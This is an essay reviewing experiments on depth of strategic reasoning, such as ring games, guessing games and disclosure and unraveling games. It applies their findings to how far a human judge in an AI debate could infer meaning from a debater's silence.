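Kneeland's ring game gives more information about each person than a guess does. It has four seats, and only the player in seat 4 has a dominant strategy. The other players' earnings each depend on the choice made in the next-numbered seat.

Each person played all four seats in two versions of the ring. The versions differed only in the payoffs for seat 4, where the dominant choice was *a* in the first version and *c* in the second. What matters is how far around the ring a person carries that change. The individual choices in Kneeland's *Supplement to "Identifying Higher-Order Rationality"* (2015) show these typical patterns, with the choice in the first version followed by the choice in the second:

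| Order of rationality | Seat 1 | Seat 2 | Seat 3 | Seat 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, a | b, b | a, a | a, c |
| 2 | a, a | b, b | a, b | a, c |
| 3 | a, a | b, a | a, b | a, c |
| 4 or higher | a, c | b, a | a, b | a, c |

A person of order 1 picks the dominant choice in seat 4 but, in seat 3, doesn't work out that the player in seat 4 will do so too. Since seat 3's payoffs are the same in both versions, this person makes the same choice in both. A person of order 2 expects the player in seat 4 to switch and therefore switches in seat 3. A person of order 3 also switches in seat 2, expecting the player in seat 3 to anticipate the switch in seat 4. A person of order 4 also switches in seat 1.

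This method assumes that people ignore changes in payoffs that are too far away for them to reason about. Without this assumption, a switch in seat 1 could come from a person who was choosing at random or had changed their mind. Kneeland made random choices less likely to match a pattern by requiring the choices in all the seats to fit together. Of 116 people, 79 made choices that matched one of the patterns exactly, and most of the rest were one choice away.

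Kneeland classified 93% of the whole sample as rational. 71% also believed that others were rational, 44% held second-order beliefs (they believed that others believed this too), and 22% held at least third-order beliefs. Some of the failures may have had little to do with strategy, since most of the people not classified as rational had failed a short quiz about the instructions, compared with 2 of the 26 who held at least third-order beliefs.

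The conditions in Kneeland's experiment favoured careful thought. Players could see all four payoff tables on screen, had to spend at least 90 seconds on each game, and learned nothing about the others' choices until the end. A debate judge has no payoff table for Alice or Bob, and must also work out how Bob would have behaved if Alice's claim had been false.

### Levels in repeated games

Gill and Rosokha had 394 students play 25 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. At the start of each one, students picked one of ten strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. In the first and last games, they also estimated how many of the others would pick each strategy. Gill and Rosokha used both the choices and the estimates to tell levels of reasoning apart.

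Level 0 here means picking one of the ten strategies at random. Since nobody fits level 1 or level 2 perfectly, Gill and Rosokha had to decide how much error to allow. If they allowed almost none, hardly anyone would fit either level, and if they allowed too much, most people would fit both. They chose the amount that let them assign the most students to a single level:

| | First game | Last game |
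|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Fits both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Fits neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Between 20% and 55% of students were at level 2 in the first game, depending on how one counts those who fit both levels. In the last game, the range was 33% to 58%. Students who scored higher on a test of visual patterns were more likely to be at level 2 rather than level 1.

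The increase suggests that experience helps, and a judge who has seen many debates may also understand them better than a beginner. But after every game, the students saw how each opponent had played and how much they themselves had earned. When debate is used in practice, judges often won't find out who was right, so they may learn more slowly or learn the wrong lesson.

Gill and Rosokha didn't look for level 3 reasoning. They thought it implausible that many people would reason that far about ten strategies, each a plan for a whole repeated game. A debate also takes several turns, so in this respect it is more like their experiment than a guessing game.

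### The estimates on one scale

This table shows the share of people who take at least a given number of steps. The first four rows were calculated from published values of τ using the Poisson formula. In the fifth row, each shekel below 20 counts as a step, and the last row shows orders of rationality instead of steps.

| Estimate | 1 or more | 2 or more | 3 or more | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
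| Many games, τ = 1.5 | 78% | 44% | 19% | 7% |
| Nagel's students, τ = 1.1 | 67% | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 142 games, no mistakes above step 0, τ = 0.73 | 52% | 17% | 4% | 1% |
| 142 games, with cheap mistakes, τ = 1.12 | 67% | 31% | 10% | 3% |
| 11–20 game | 94% | 82% | 52% | 20% |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, first game | 69% | 20–55% | not estimated | not estimated |
| Ring games | 93% | 71% | 44% | 22% |

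The number 44% appears twice but measures different things. In the first row, it is the share of people who take at least two steps. In Kneeland's results, it is the share who hold second-order beliefs. These don't correspond to two steps, because Kneeland counts being rational as order 1, which makes a second-order belief order 3.

Someone who takes one step is already rational, though naive about others, and someone who takes two steps responds to a person who takes one. Two steps therefore correspond most closely to order 2, so the 44% is best compared with Kneeland's 71%.

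The gap is then 27 percentage points, or roughly one step. A Poisson distribution with τ = 2.5 would put 92%, 71%, 46% and 24% of people at or above steps 1, 2, 3 and 4. These nearly match Kneeland's figures, although her method doesn't assume a Poisson distribution.

Part of the gap comes from how people are counted at step 0. As Crawford and colleagues point out, the cognitive hierarchy model also uses its random players to account for errors, so it can count a thoughtful person who makes a mistake as someone who took no steps. Kneeland's method allows one odd choice out of eight. If we leave out everyone at step 0 or order 0, the shares at 2 or more become 57% and 76%, and the gap shrinks to 19 points.

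Steps are also more demanding than orders, because orders only rule out choices. Someone may believe that others are rational but not share the model's assumption about what naive players do. That person can reach order 2 in a ring, yet their choices can still look random under a model of steps.

The implications of these figures for a debate judge also depend on where we start counting steps. Interpreting Bob's silence seems to take at least order 3, which 44% of Kneeland's subjects reached. If it counts as step 2 on the ladder of judging and τ is 1.5, 44% of people could do it, so the two estimates happen to agree. But if step 0 is a judge who flips a coin, interpreting the silence becomes step 3 and the share falls to 19%. Nobody has tested either percentage in a debate.

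### Does the game produce the level?

Kneeland's higher numbers may also come from the ring structure. Each player's payoff table refers to exactly one neighbour, so following the tables from one player to the next leads a person through the right steps in the right order. *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* (Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this makes people look more sophisticated than they are.

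The e-ring game has the same number of steps but no obvious chain. Two players each automatically receive one or two messages, and a player's payoffs depend on how many that player got. A player is often unsure how many the other got and so has to consider two possible opponents at once.

In Madrid, 229 engineering students played ring games, e-ring games, guessing games and two games with ordinary payoff tables. Thirty-six of them showed no sign of order 2 in either the payoff-table games or a guessing game with a target of one third of the average. Six of these 36 were classified at order 4 in the ring games, but none were in the e-ring games. Students also did better in the e-ring games if they had played the ring games first. They probably learned from the ring games how to think about the problem. Tiredness can't explain the improvement, because it would have made their later choices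 worse.

In the 2021 version of their paper, Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues conclude that ring games push people towards the highest order the game can detect. They also find that guessing games and ordinary payoff tables overstate reasoning at order 2 and above, for a different reason. In the two-thirds game, a low guess counts as a high order however the player arrived at it, and many students who guessed low said they had picked a birthday or a lucky number.

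They also question Kneeland's assumption that people ignore distant changes in payoffs. They cite an experiment by Lim and Xiong in which people played the same ring games several times, and up to 77% changed at least one choice. Some of the switches that Kneeland attributed to reasoning may therefore have been noise. However, 21 of Kneeland's subjects exactly matched the whole pattern for order 4, which noise alone would rarely produce.

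So Kneeland's 44% at order 3 is probably too high for people who have to find the steps on their own. But the ring's effect on the students is encouraging, because it suggests that people take more steps when someone has laid them out.

### Does a person have a level?

In the Madrid experiment, the same person's level also changed a lot between games. None of the 229 students had the same order in every game, and only 14% stayed within two adjacent orders. The correlation between a student's order in the ring games and in the two-thirds game was 0.09. Even between the ring and e-ring games, it was only 0.24. It was 0.67 between the two guessing games, which are nearly the same game.

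Some of this is measurement error, since a single guess is a poor measure. But the students' rankings also changed from game to game. If we pick two students at random, there is only a 29% chance that one does at least as well as the other in every kind of game. A developer who used a guessing game to select debate judges would therefore learn little about how those judges reason in debates.

Averages for whole groups may be more reliable. Crawford and colleagues say the distribution of levels is fairly stable across settings, with most people at levels 1 and 2. The Madrid results only partly support this. The most common order was 1 in the ring games, the e-ring games and the one-third guessing game, 2 in the payoff tables, and 4 in the two-thirds game, where lucky numbers distorted the results.

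Cerigioni and colleagues also assigned each student the order he or she showed most often. By that measure, 54% were at order 2 or above, and 19% were at order 3 or above. These figures are probably a better guide than those from any single game, because a lucky guess or a helpful layout affects them less. The 54% lies between the Poisson model's 44% and Kneeland's 71%. The 19% suggests that considerably fewer than half of people reach the order that reading silence seems to require.

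Even a perfect measurement of someone's level wouldn't show why they stopped there. A player who guesses 22 may be unable to think further, or may expect everyone else to guess 33. Liu (2024) proved in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability* that these explanations are generally impossible to tell apart from choices alone. In Liu's model, players who can reason without limit but believe that everyone else is at a lower level make the same choices as the cognitive hierarchy predicts. Judges who ignore Bob's silence could therefore be capable of interpreting it but doubt that Bob thought about it at all.

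## Whether people can follow more levels than they use

Why people stop reasoning early matters for debate because the judge knows that the debaters are strong. If most people stop early because they expect little of others, judges should go further than the players in Nagel's guessing game did. If people stop because they can't go further, knowing that the debaters are strong won't help.

Debaters can also explain their reasoning to the judge, which is help that players in these games don't get. In the lease debate, Alice could use her last turn to argue that Bob would have quoted an overriding clause if there were one. The judge would then only have to follow the step 2 inference, which is usually easier than thinking of it, so the estimates from games may be too low for judges. But Alice would want to make this argument whether or not the lease contained such a clause.

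Choices alone generally don't show whether a player's level of reasoning reflects their ability or their beliefs about opponents, so experimenters have changed those beliefs, or players' understanding of the game, and checked whether their choices change too.

### Opponents known to be rational

*Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (Agranov, Potamites and colleagues, 2012) found that people adjust their guesses in the two-thirds game to how sophisticated they think the other players are. For example, they guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates.

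Chen, Fong and Lin (2024), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, gave people opponents whose rationality they had no reason to doubt. They analysed the choices of 293 students in Taiwan, who played slightly modified ring games and a two-player guessing game. In one condition, the students played against computers. The instructions said the computers try to earn as much as possible, believe that everyone else does too, and believe that everyone believes this about the computers. In the other condition, the students played against choices that other students had made earlier. In both conditions, the students' choices didn't affect anyone else's earnings, so kindness and fairness can't explain any differences between the conditions.

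In the guessing games, 36% of the students reached order 3 or higher against the computers, compared with 20% against other students' choices. In the three harder seats of the ring, the share who chose the equilibrium was 10 to 15 percentage points higher against the computers. But when Chen and colleagues classified each student by the lower of their orders in the two kinds of game, about 70% were below order 3. Since interpreting Bob's silence seems to take order 3, only about 30% would be able to interpret it by this strict measure, even with an opponent they knew to be rational.

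Levels also became slightly more stable. Against the computers, 38% of the students had the same order in both kinds of game, six percentage points more than if the two orders had been unrelated. Against other students' choices, the share was no higher than chance. The best players were the most consistent. Of those who chose the equilibrium throughout the ring games, 66% also did so throughout the guessing games against computers, compared with 38% against students' choices.

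Most students at order 2 in the ring games fell to order 1 in the guessing games, and nobody was at order 3 in both. Chen and colleagues suspect that many people at the middle orders were only avoiding obviously bad choices, not reasoning in steps. If so, most judges might be able to follow either a whole chain of inferences or hardly any of it.

The description of the computers may also have taught some students how to reason, because it set out the layers one by one. Such teaching would distort a measure of their ability, but a debate judge could get similar instructions.

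Real AI systems aren't guaranteed to be rational. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player version of the two-thirds game, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess fell from 29 to 23, and the share who guessed zero rose from 4% to 15%. Practice may explain some of this change. When the analysis excluded the session in which students played this game before any of the others, the fall in the average was no longer statistically significant, and the rise in zeros was borderline.

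The students expected too much of these models, which were early versions and both guessed 50. Of the 11 students who guessed zero against them, six said that AI could reason its way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize, and one expected them to cooperate at least with each other. A judge who expected two debaters to cooperate would have little reason to trust Bob's silence.

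People can also believe that an opponent is rational without being able to predict what the opponent will do. In *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2021) asked people how much they valued playing two games. In the smaller game, the opponent has a dominant strategy, so anyone who thinks the opponent is rational knows what the opponent will do. The larger game is worth more only to people who can predict the opponent as level-k models assume. Among people who believed their opponent was rational, 64% acted as if they couldn't make that prediction.

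Facing a stronger opponent doesn't seem to have caused this. About 70% of the participants behaved the same way whether the opponent was an undergraduate or a doctoral student in economics. Another 12% could predict only the undergraduates, and 18% only the doctoral students. Still, a judge may be sure that Bob is clever without knowing why he didn't challenge a claim.

People who can't predict an opponent may prefer to play safe. In Chen and colleagues' ring games, some seats required reasoning above order 2. In those seats, 43% of the order-2 students chose the option whose worst outcome was best when they faced computers, compared with 24% when they faced other students' choices. A judge could similarly ignore the debaters' motives and rely on whatever can be checked directly, which would work well if the debate had reached something checkable.

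### Two kinds of ability

People who look like shallow thinkers may be unsure what others will do. *Bounded Reasoning* (Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland, 2016) gives an example in which Ann has to respond to Bob, who will probably pick his best option but might pick his lucky number instead. One of Ann's options pays 18 if Bob picks his best option and 2 if he picks his lucky number. Another pays 16 in both cases.

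If Ann is certain that Bob is rational, she should take the option that can pay 18. If she is only 80% sure, that option is worth 14.8 on average, so she should take the guaranteed 16. This choice would give her a low order of rationality, even though she has thought carefully about Bob. Similarly, a judge who gives an uncontested claim a probability of 0.89 instead of 1 is allowing for the chance that Bob missed something, and is reasoning just as deeply.

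Friedenberg and colleagues used the two versions of Kneeland's game, which differ only in how Bob's payoffs are arranged, to tell Ann apart from someone who isn't thinking about Bob at all. Ann has no reason to change her choice between versions if she has no theory of how Bob plays. If she does have a theory, she may choose differently, because rearranging Bob's payoffs moves both his best option and his lucky number.

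By this test, 66% of Kneeland's subjects could reason to at least a third level and 38% to at least a fourth. Kneeland had placed 44% and 22% at the corresponding orders of rationality. Of the subjects with an order of only 1 or 2, 47% could reason further. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* (Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2023) reports a new experiment in which at least 60% of people could reason further than their order of rationality showed. Those people earned more on average than the rest, so their doubts about the other players may have been sensible.

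Jin (2021), in *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, got a less encouraging result. Jin compared ordinary ring games with a version in which people move in turn. Playing at the same level takes one more step of reasoning in the turn-taking version, so people already at their limit should fail to do it. Jin concluded that more than half of the people at levels 2 and 3 were at their limit.

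Both results can be right, because they concern different abilities. Friedenberg and colleagues count Ann as able to reason about Bob if she has any theory of how his payoffs affect his choice. Jin tested whether people could work out one more best response. A judge needs something closer to what Jin tested, because the judge has to work out that attacking a false claim would have been Bob's best move, not just that Bob has some way of choosing what to say. So Jin's result is probably the better guide for judges who have to find the inference themselves.

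### When another step isn't worth the effort

How far someone can reason may also depend on what is at stake. In Alaoui and Penta's *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (2017), people stop reasoning when the next step would take more effort than the possible gain seems worth. Each step takes less effort for people who are good at this kind of problem, and the possible gain is larger when the prize is larger.

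This sets the highest level a person can reach, but people don't always use it. They play one level above what they expect from their opponent, or at their own limit if that is lower. Suppose Ann can manage three steps for a small prize and six for a large one, while Bob can manage four for a small prize. When both prizes are small, Ann plays at level 3 because she can't reason any further. If only her prize grows, she can see that Bob will stop at level 4, so she plays at level 5. If Bob's prize also grows and he can go at least as far as she can, she plays at her new limit, level 6.

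Alaoui and Penta tested this in Barcelona with a variant of the 11–20 game in which asking for one token less counts as one more step. They raised the bonus for undercutting the opponent by exactly one from 20 tokens (€1) to 80 (€4). In an experiment with 60 students, people took more steps when only their own bonus rose, although this result was borderline. When the opponent's bonus rose too, they took about another half step. So people seem to consider how much reason the opponent has to think hard.

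In another experiment, they gave 80 students a tutorial that explained the chain of best replies down to 11. Those students then played against people who hadn't seen the tutorial. If students had stopped early only because of what they expected from such opponents, the tutorial should not have changed how they played.

The students knew which of two groups each opponent belonged to. In some sessions the groups were mathematics and science students and humanities students, and in others they were high and low scorers on a short test. Everyone seemed to regard the first group in each pair as stronger:

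| Students | Opponents | Average change after the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger group | Weaker group | No significant change |
| Stronger group | Stronger group | 0.71 steps further |
| Weaker group | Weaker group | 0.85 steps further |
| Weaker group | Stronger group | 1.92 steps further |

The tutorial made the most difference to students who thought their opponents were stronger. A human judge watching two capable AI systems is in a similar position, so judges may well reason as far as they can, and a good explanation might then take them one or two steps further. A tutorial made no significant difference to the 60 students in the other experiment, who knew nothing about their opponents and seem to have assumed they were already ahead.

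Even when both players had seen the tutorial's full explanation, only about half of the students chose 11, the final step in the reasoning. Some may not have understood the explanation, and others may have doubted that their opponents understood it.

Judges' effort could be a practical problem for debate. Someone who judges dozens of debates a day for a fixed fee has little reason to take a third step of reasoning in any of them. A bonus for correct verdicts might help, but only on questions where somebody already knows the answer.

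### Following someone else's argument

The experimenters who wrote the tutorial had nothing to gain from misleading anyone. In *Persuasion*, Penczynski (2015) studied what happens when the reasoning comes from another player. In one experiment, 84 people played the two-thirds game in teams of two. Each partner proposed a number and explained it in one written message. After reading each other's messages, both made a final choice, and a computer randomly picked one of the two choices as the team's entry. Research assistants then counted the steps of reasoning that each message clearly contained.

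Twenty-five players received a message with more steps than their own. The partner had proposed a lower number in 22 of these cases, and 19 of those players then lowered theirs, usually by most of the difference. Another 25 players received a message with fewer steps than their own. The partner had proposed a higher number in 22 of these cases, but only nine of those players raised theirs, mostly by a small amount.

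Penczynski found the same pattern in a game where one team hides a treasure in one of four places and another team looks for it. Among players who at first disagreed with their partner, 15 out of 35 adopted the choice of a partner who had reasoned further, compared with 3 out of 35 when the partner had reasoned less far.

This suggests that people can often use a better argument than they would have come up with themselves. But in the two-thirds game, 21 of the 25 players who received a more advanced message had shown no strategic reasoning in their own messages, and all but one of the advanced messages contained only one or two steps. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether someone who already reasons at step 2 can follow an argument at step 3.

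Penczynski also says that the data can't show whether players were persuaded because they understood the arguments or because complex arguments carry authority, and notes that the same question matters for juries. There is some evidence that content mattered, since the number of reasoning steps in a message predicted how far people moved, while its length had no significant effect once Penczynski accounted for the content. But an impressive chain of reasoning can persuade a reader who hasn't checked any of it.

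A third experiment gives some reason to worry about this. Penczynski had 138 students answer questions about historical dates, again in pairs that exchanged messages. Messages were more persuasive when they contained more relevant facts or a narrower range of possible years. But the students' final answers were not significantly closer to the truth than their first ones.

One student guessed that Copernicus was born in 1456. The partner suggested 1630, reasoning that Copernicus did most of his work in the 1650s and 1660s and was probably in his twenties or thirties by then. The student switched to 1630. Copernicus was born in 1473, so the first guess was good and the argument for changing it was bad. (Penczynski gives the answer as 1543, the year Copernicus died, which may have distorted the accuracy figures a little.)

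A better test of understanding would compare a sound argument with an equally long one that contains a false step. If both were equally persuasive, people would probably be responding to how sophisticated the argument sounds. Penczynski suggests varying the messages in this way, but the players in these experiments wrote their own messages.

The partners also shared any prize, so neither had a reason to mislead the other. In a debate, both sides can offer the judge sophisticated reasoning. Alice can say that Bob would have attacked her claim if it were false, and Bob can reply that he didn't have room and that Alice was counting on this. Bob's argument goes a step further than Alice's, but that doesn't make it true. A judge who always sided with the more sophisticated argument would reward whichever debater added the last step.

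### Stories about what others think

Psychologists have tested a related ability by having people read short stories and answer questions about what A thinks that B thinks that C thinks. Friedenberg and Kneeland cite experiments by Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall (1998) and by Stiller and Dunbar (2007) as evidence that people struggle beyond a certain number of layers, even when the sentences have nothing to do with rationality. O'Grady and colleagues (2015) found that people could follow more layers with better materials, so some of the difficulty may come from how the stories present the beliefs.

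Long sentences of this kind are hard to hold in mind, so poor memory might also explain why people use few levels in games. Chen and colleagues found no sign of this when they tested how many digits their students could remember. But against the computers, each correct answer on a three-question test of resisting tempting wrong answers was associated with an order about 0.3 higher in the ring games and almost 0.6 higher in the guessing games.

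Chen and colleagues also gave their students a short sequence of decisions in which the best first move depended on what they would choose later. Students who got the first move right scored about 0.6 orders higher in the ring games and 0.8 higher in the guessing games. Remembering digits isn't the same as keeping track of beliefs, but these results suggest that many people fail to notice the next step rather than forget the earlier ones. A written argument could help them notice it.

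Practice can help too. Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play two guessing games, each with only two players, in which the best guess was zero. Six students guessed zero in both games, one only in the first, and nine only in the second, although nobody had told them how they had done in the first. Some may have guessed zero by accident, but probably most worked it out after more thought.

A debate judge might learn less from practice than these students did, because a player can check the answer to the two-player game alone, while the correct reading of Bob's silence depends on Bob.

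Story tests also leave out much of the judge's work. The reader has to remember who believes what, while the judge has to infer it from what Alice and Bob say and don't say. Alice and Bob also each argue for a particular verdict, but a story's narrator has no stake in the reader's answer. Guessing games and ring games do have opponents with their own interests, but those opponents don't speak, so they can't talk a player into a mistake.

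## How people read silence in disclosure experiments

Disclosure games come closer to judging a debate, because a player has to work out why an interested party kept quiet. One player, the sender, has a piece of evidence and decides whether to reveal it. The other, the receiver, sees either the evidence or nothing, and then acts. In most versions the sender can't lie, so the receiver only has to work out what silence means.

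Shoppers have the same problem when a product has no nutrition label. The economist Alan Mathios found that before US law required these labels, low-fat products carried them while fattier ones often didn't, so a shopper could have inferred that an unlabeled product was probably high in fat.

In a debate, when Bob decides whether to attack one of Alice's claims, he is the sender, the judge is the receiver, and his evidence is his best objection. His silence suggests that this objection is weak, which supports Alice's claim. A judge who trusts silent senders too much will therefore give Alice's uncontested claims too little credit. Alice is also a sender, because she may know facts that hurt her own case, and a judge who trusts her silence too much will side with her too often.

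### Unraveling with four qualities

Economic theory predicts that senders in these games will disclose nearly all their evidence, because receivers read silence as bad news and senders know this. Economists call this argument unraveling. *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games* (Li and Schipper, 2020) splits it into levels of reasoning.

In their game, a seller has a good of quality 1, 2, 3 or 4. The buyer does best to buy one unit if the quality is 1, two units if it is 2, and so on, but the seller always wants to sell more. The seller's message must include the true quality but can be vague. With a good of quality 2, for example, the seller can say "2", "2 or 3" or "1, 2, 3 or 4". The last message rules nothing out, so it amounts to silence.

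| Level | Player | What the player works out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer | A message that names one quality must be true, so "4" means 4 |
| 2 | Seller | With quality 4, say exactly "4", because anything vaguer might sell fewer units |
| 3 | Buyer | Vaguer messages can't come from quality 4, so "3 or 4" means 3 |
| 4 | Seller | With quality 3, say "3 or 4" |
| 5 | Buyer | "2, 3 or 4" means 2 |
| 6 | Seller | With quality 2, say "2, 3 or 4" |
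| 7 | Buyer | "1, 2, 3 or 4" means 1 |

A seller with quality 3 says "3 or 4" rather than "3" because a naive buyer might then buy four units.

These levels work like orders of rationality. A buyer needs level 7 to interpret complete silence when there are four qualities, but only level 3 when there are two. The two-quality game is closer to the simplest question about Bob, whether he has a refutation, and its level matches the earlier estimate that reading his silence takes at least order 3. If his possible objections range from weak to devastating, working out exactly what his silence means takes more levels.

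The count also depends on how a naive buyer behaves. Suppose sellers can only reveal the quality or stay silent, and a naive buyer takes silence to mean average quality, 2.5. Sellers with quality 3 or 4 then gain by revealing it. Once they do, silence means 1 or 2, an average of 1.5, so sellers with quality 2 reveal it too, and silence means 1. The buyer revises their reading of silence twice, compared with three times in the table.

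### Too much trust in silence

In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested a version without vague messages. At Harvard Business School, 324 people, most of them undergraduates, played 45 rounds in changing pairs. In each round, a computer drew a number from 1 to 5 and showed it to the sender, who could report it or skip. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. If information unravels fully, senders reveal every number above 1, and receivers guess 1 when the sender skips.

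Senders revealed 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s about 80% of the time, but 2s only 45% of the time and 1s only 11%. Without feedback, receivers took silence as a sign of a low number but still guessed too high. Their guesses after silence averaged 2.2 or 2.3, while the numbers that senders withheld averaged 1.7 or 1.8.

If silence had carried no information, the best guess would have been around 3, so receivers moved about 60% of the way from 3 to the correct average. In the earlier Bayes example, a judge who moved 60% of the way after the careful opponent's silence would go from 0.5 to about 0.73 instead of 0.89. Nobody has tested whether this proportion carries over to debate. Receivers also varied widely around it. Jin and colleagues estimated that most were either almost completely naive or hardly naive at all.

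Receivers went wrong partly because they misjudged how senders behave. In the groups without feedback, they thought senders had revealed about 27% of the 2s, when the real figure was 42% or 43%. They also underestimated how often senders revealed 3s. If you think senders often hide decent numbers, you will treat silence as weaker evidence of a low number. A debate judge would make a similar mistake by underestimating how often Bob attacks false claims.

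Receivers guessed above 2 on average after silence, so a sender with a 2 did better by hiding it, and senders took advantage of this. Senders who kept the same role throughout predicted an average guess of 2.27, and the actual average was 2.24. In every group, more than 85% of senders' decisions fitted what they said they expected from receivers.

Even when people in some groups switched between the two roles, they were shrewder as senders than as receivers. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's job may be more complex because it requires thinking through hypothetical cases. A receiver has to imagine what senders with each of the five numbers would have done, whereas a sender mainly has to predict one guess. Debate judges are always in the receiver's position.

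Higher stakes didn't help receivers much. In one extra decision worth ten times as much, receivers lost about 9% of what they could have expected to earn, compared with 10.5% in the ordinary rounds, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### What feedback changed

In one condition, players learned the true number after every round. This table shows how far the average guess after silence exceeded the average number that senders had withheld:

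| Condition | First 15 rounds | Last 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 0.30 | 0.03 |

When receivers got feedback, their mistakes had almost disappeared by the end, and senders responded by revealing more of their 2s. Receivers who had just learned that they had guessed too high tended to guess lower the next time.

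General statistics helped much less. After the 45 rounds, the 210 people in the groups with changing roles saw how often senders in their session had revealed and withheld each number. They then played five more rounds, but their guesses after silence didn't improve and, if anything, went up slightly. So telling judges how often debaters miss false claims may not help them much. Practice debates seem more promising if judges immediately find out whether an uncontested claim was true. Researchers could build these from questions with known answers, although what judges learn would apply only to debaters who behave like the ones in the practice debates.

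### An experiment that found deeper reasoning

Li and Schipper reached a more optimistic conclusion. They had 372 people at the University of California, Davis play 30 rounds of their seller and buyer game. Half played with four qualities throughout, and the other half played 15 rounds with two qualities followed by 15 with four. In the group that always had four qualities, both seller and buyer behaved in a way that fits unraveling in 76% of rounds, compared with 12% expected from random choices. Li and Schipper classified 62% of these buyers as level 7 or higher and 15% of the sellers as level 6 or higher. Researchers using other methods rarely classify anyone above level 4.

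The way Li and Schipper counted levels probably explains much of this. They credited players with the highest level that fit their choices. A buyer who hears "4" and buys four units fits level 7, even though this choice requires only level 1. A buyer who hears "1, 2, 3 or 4" and buys one unit also fits level 7, but may just be assuming the worst of anyone who is vague. The share of buyers who chose what the theory predicts fell from 99% to 59% as messages became vaguer, and the lower figure is more relevant to how people read silence.

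People may have behaved similarly in the two experiments. If each number counts equally, between 81% and 85% of the senders' decisions in Jin and colleagues' experiment fit full unraveling too. Jin and colleagues focused on the mistakes people made after silence, while Li and Schipper's overall figures include many easy cases.

The two experiments also differed in design. Li and Schipper's players saw their own earnings after every round, and buyers could use the payoff table to work out the true quality from them. When there were four quality levels throughout, the share of rounds that fit unraveling rose from 68% in the first half to 84% in the second. These players are therefore best compared with Jin and colleagues' feedback group, which also learned. Li and Schipper's buyers also had to buy whole units, so a buyer who was slightly too optimistic might still have made the right choice.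 Jin and colleagues let receivers guess in half steps, which made small errors visible.

Vague messages probably don't explain why these buyers did well. A message like "2, 3 or 4" could also have helped them, because it shows the lowest possible quality on the screen, while a blank message shows nothing. But Li and Schipper describe an experiment by Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann in which banning vague messages especially helped naive receivers.

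The number of qualities made little difference. In the first 15 rounds, unraveling was only five percentage points more common with two qualities than with four, and chance alone would produce a gap of about seven points. If buyers had been reasoning up from level 1, the gap should have been much larger, because the game with two qualities takes three levels and the game with four takes seven. Jin and colleagues also tested a version with ten numbers instead of five, and receivers did no worse relative to the size of the scale.

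One explanation is that many people use a shortcut, such as assuming the worst when someone is vague. Another, suggested by Li and Schipper, is that people may put less effort into simpler games. They also argue that slight scepticism isn't enough for unraveling without higher-order reasoning. That is true of a buyer who gives the worst quality only some weight, but a buyer who always assumes the worst doesn't need to reason about the seller. A judge could use a similar shortcut and accept whatever Bob doesn't dispute, but might then also do so when Bob had no chance to reply.

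Practising the simple game didn't help people with the harder one. Those who had already played 15 rounds with two qualities reached unraveling in 69% of their rounds with four, almost the same rate as beginners. Short practice debates may therefore be poor preparation for long ones.

Receivers also need to know what the sender could have revealed. Li and Schipper found some support for this in a companion experiment, in which unraveling tended to fail when buyers were unaware of something the seller might know. In the lease debate, a judge who has never heard of overriding clauses won't notice that Bob didn't quote one.

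### When each step depends on the one before

Senders can also prevent unraveling if they don't expect other senders to reveal anything. In *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) studied this with groups of six people, each playing a worker with a different productivity. Workers could pay to reveal their productivity and receive it as their wage. The others received the average productivity of everyone who concealed theirs. A formula set the wages, so nobody had to interpret silence and the experiment measured only how well senders anticipated each other.

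The six workers' productivities were 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 and 200. If nobody reveals their productivity, everyone earns the average of 483. When revealing costs 100, only the most productive worker gains by doing it, earning 507. Once that worker has revealed, the average of the others falls to 458, so the second-best worker gains by revealing and earning 482. The same reasoning continues down to the worker with 448, who needs five steps of reasoning. When revealing costs only 28, the top three workers should reveal whatever the others do, and the next two need two steps.

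In half of the groups, workers had to predict what the others would do. In the other half, they had five minutes in which they could see everyone's current choice, along with their own earnings from revealing or concealing, and could change their minds. Benndorf and colleagues call this quasi-sequential. These are the shares who revealed:

| Productivity | Steps needed at high cost | High cost, choices hidden | High cost, choices visible | Low cost, choices hidden | Low cost, choices visible |
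|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 607 | 1 | 73% | 75% | 100% | 91% |
| 582 | 2 | 91% | 75% | 80% | 100% |
| 551 | 3 | 64% | 75% | 70% | 91% |
| 510 | 4 | 45% | 67% | 80% | 100% |
| 448 | 5 | 0% | 42% | 60% | 91% |
| Average | | 55% | 67% | 78% | 95% |

The worker with 200 never gains by revealing, and nobody in that role revealed. When the cost was high and choices were hidden, the other workers revealed much less often as the number of steps increased. In a 2015 experiment by the same economists, people were also less likely to reveal when it took more steps to see that they should. In 2017 they measured individual levels in a similar game and found that 82% of people could take at least one step, 69% at least two, 45% at least three, 25% at least four and 7% at least five. These figures are fairly close to Kneeland's for orders 1 to 4.

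Each percentage in the table comes from only 10 to 12 people, so small differences mean little. Visible choices increased revelation overall, but the effect was only borderline statistically significant, and it was not significant at the high cost.

A worker who could follow all five steps of reasoning might still conceal if they doubted that everyone above them had revealed. The worker with 448, for example, earns 348 by revealing at the high cost. Concealing pays 324 if everyone above has revealed, but 386 if the worker with 510 is the only one above who has not.

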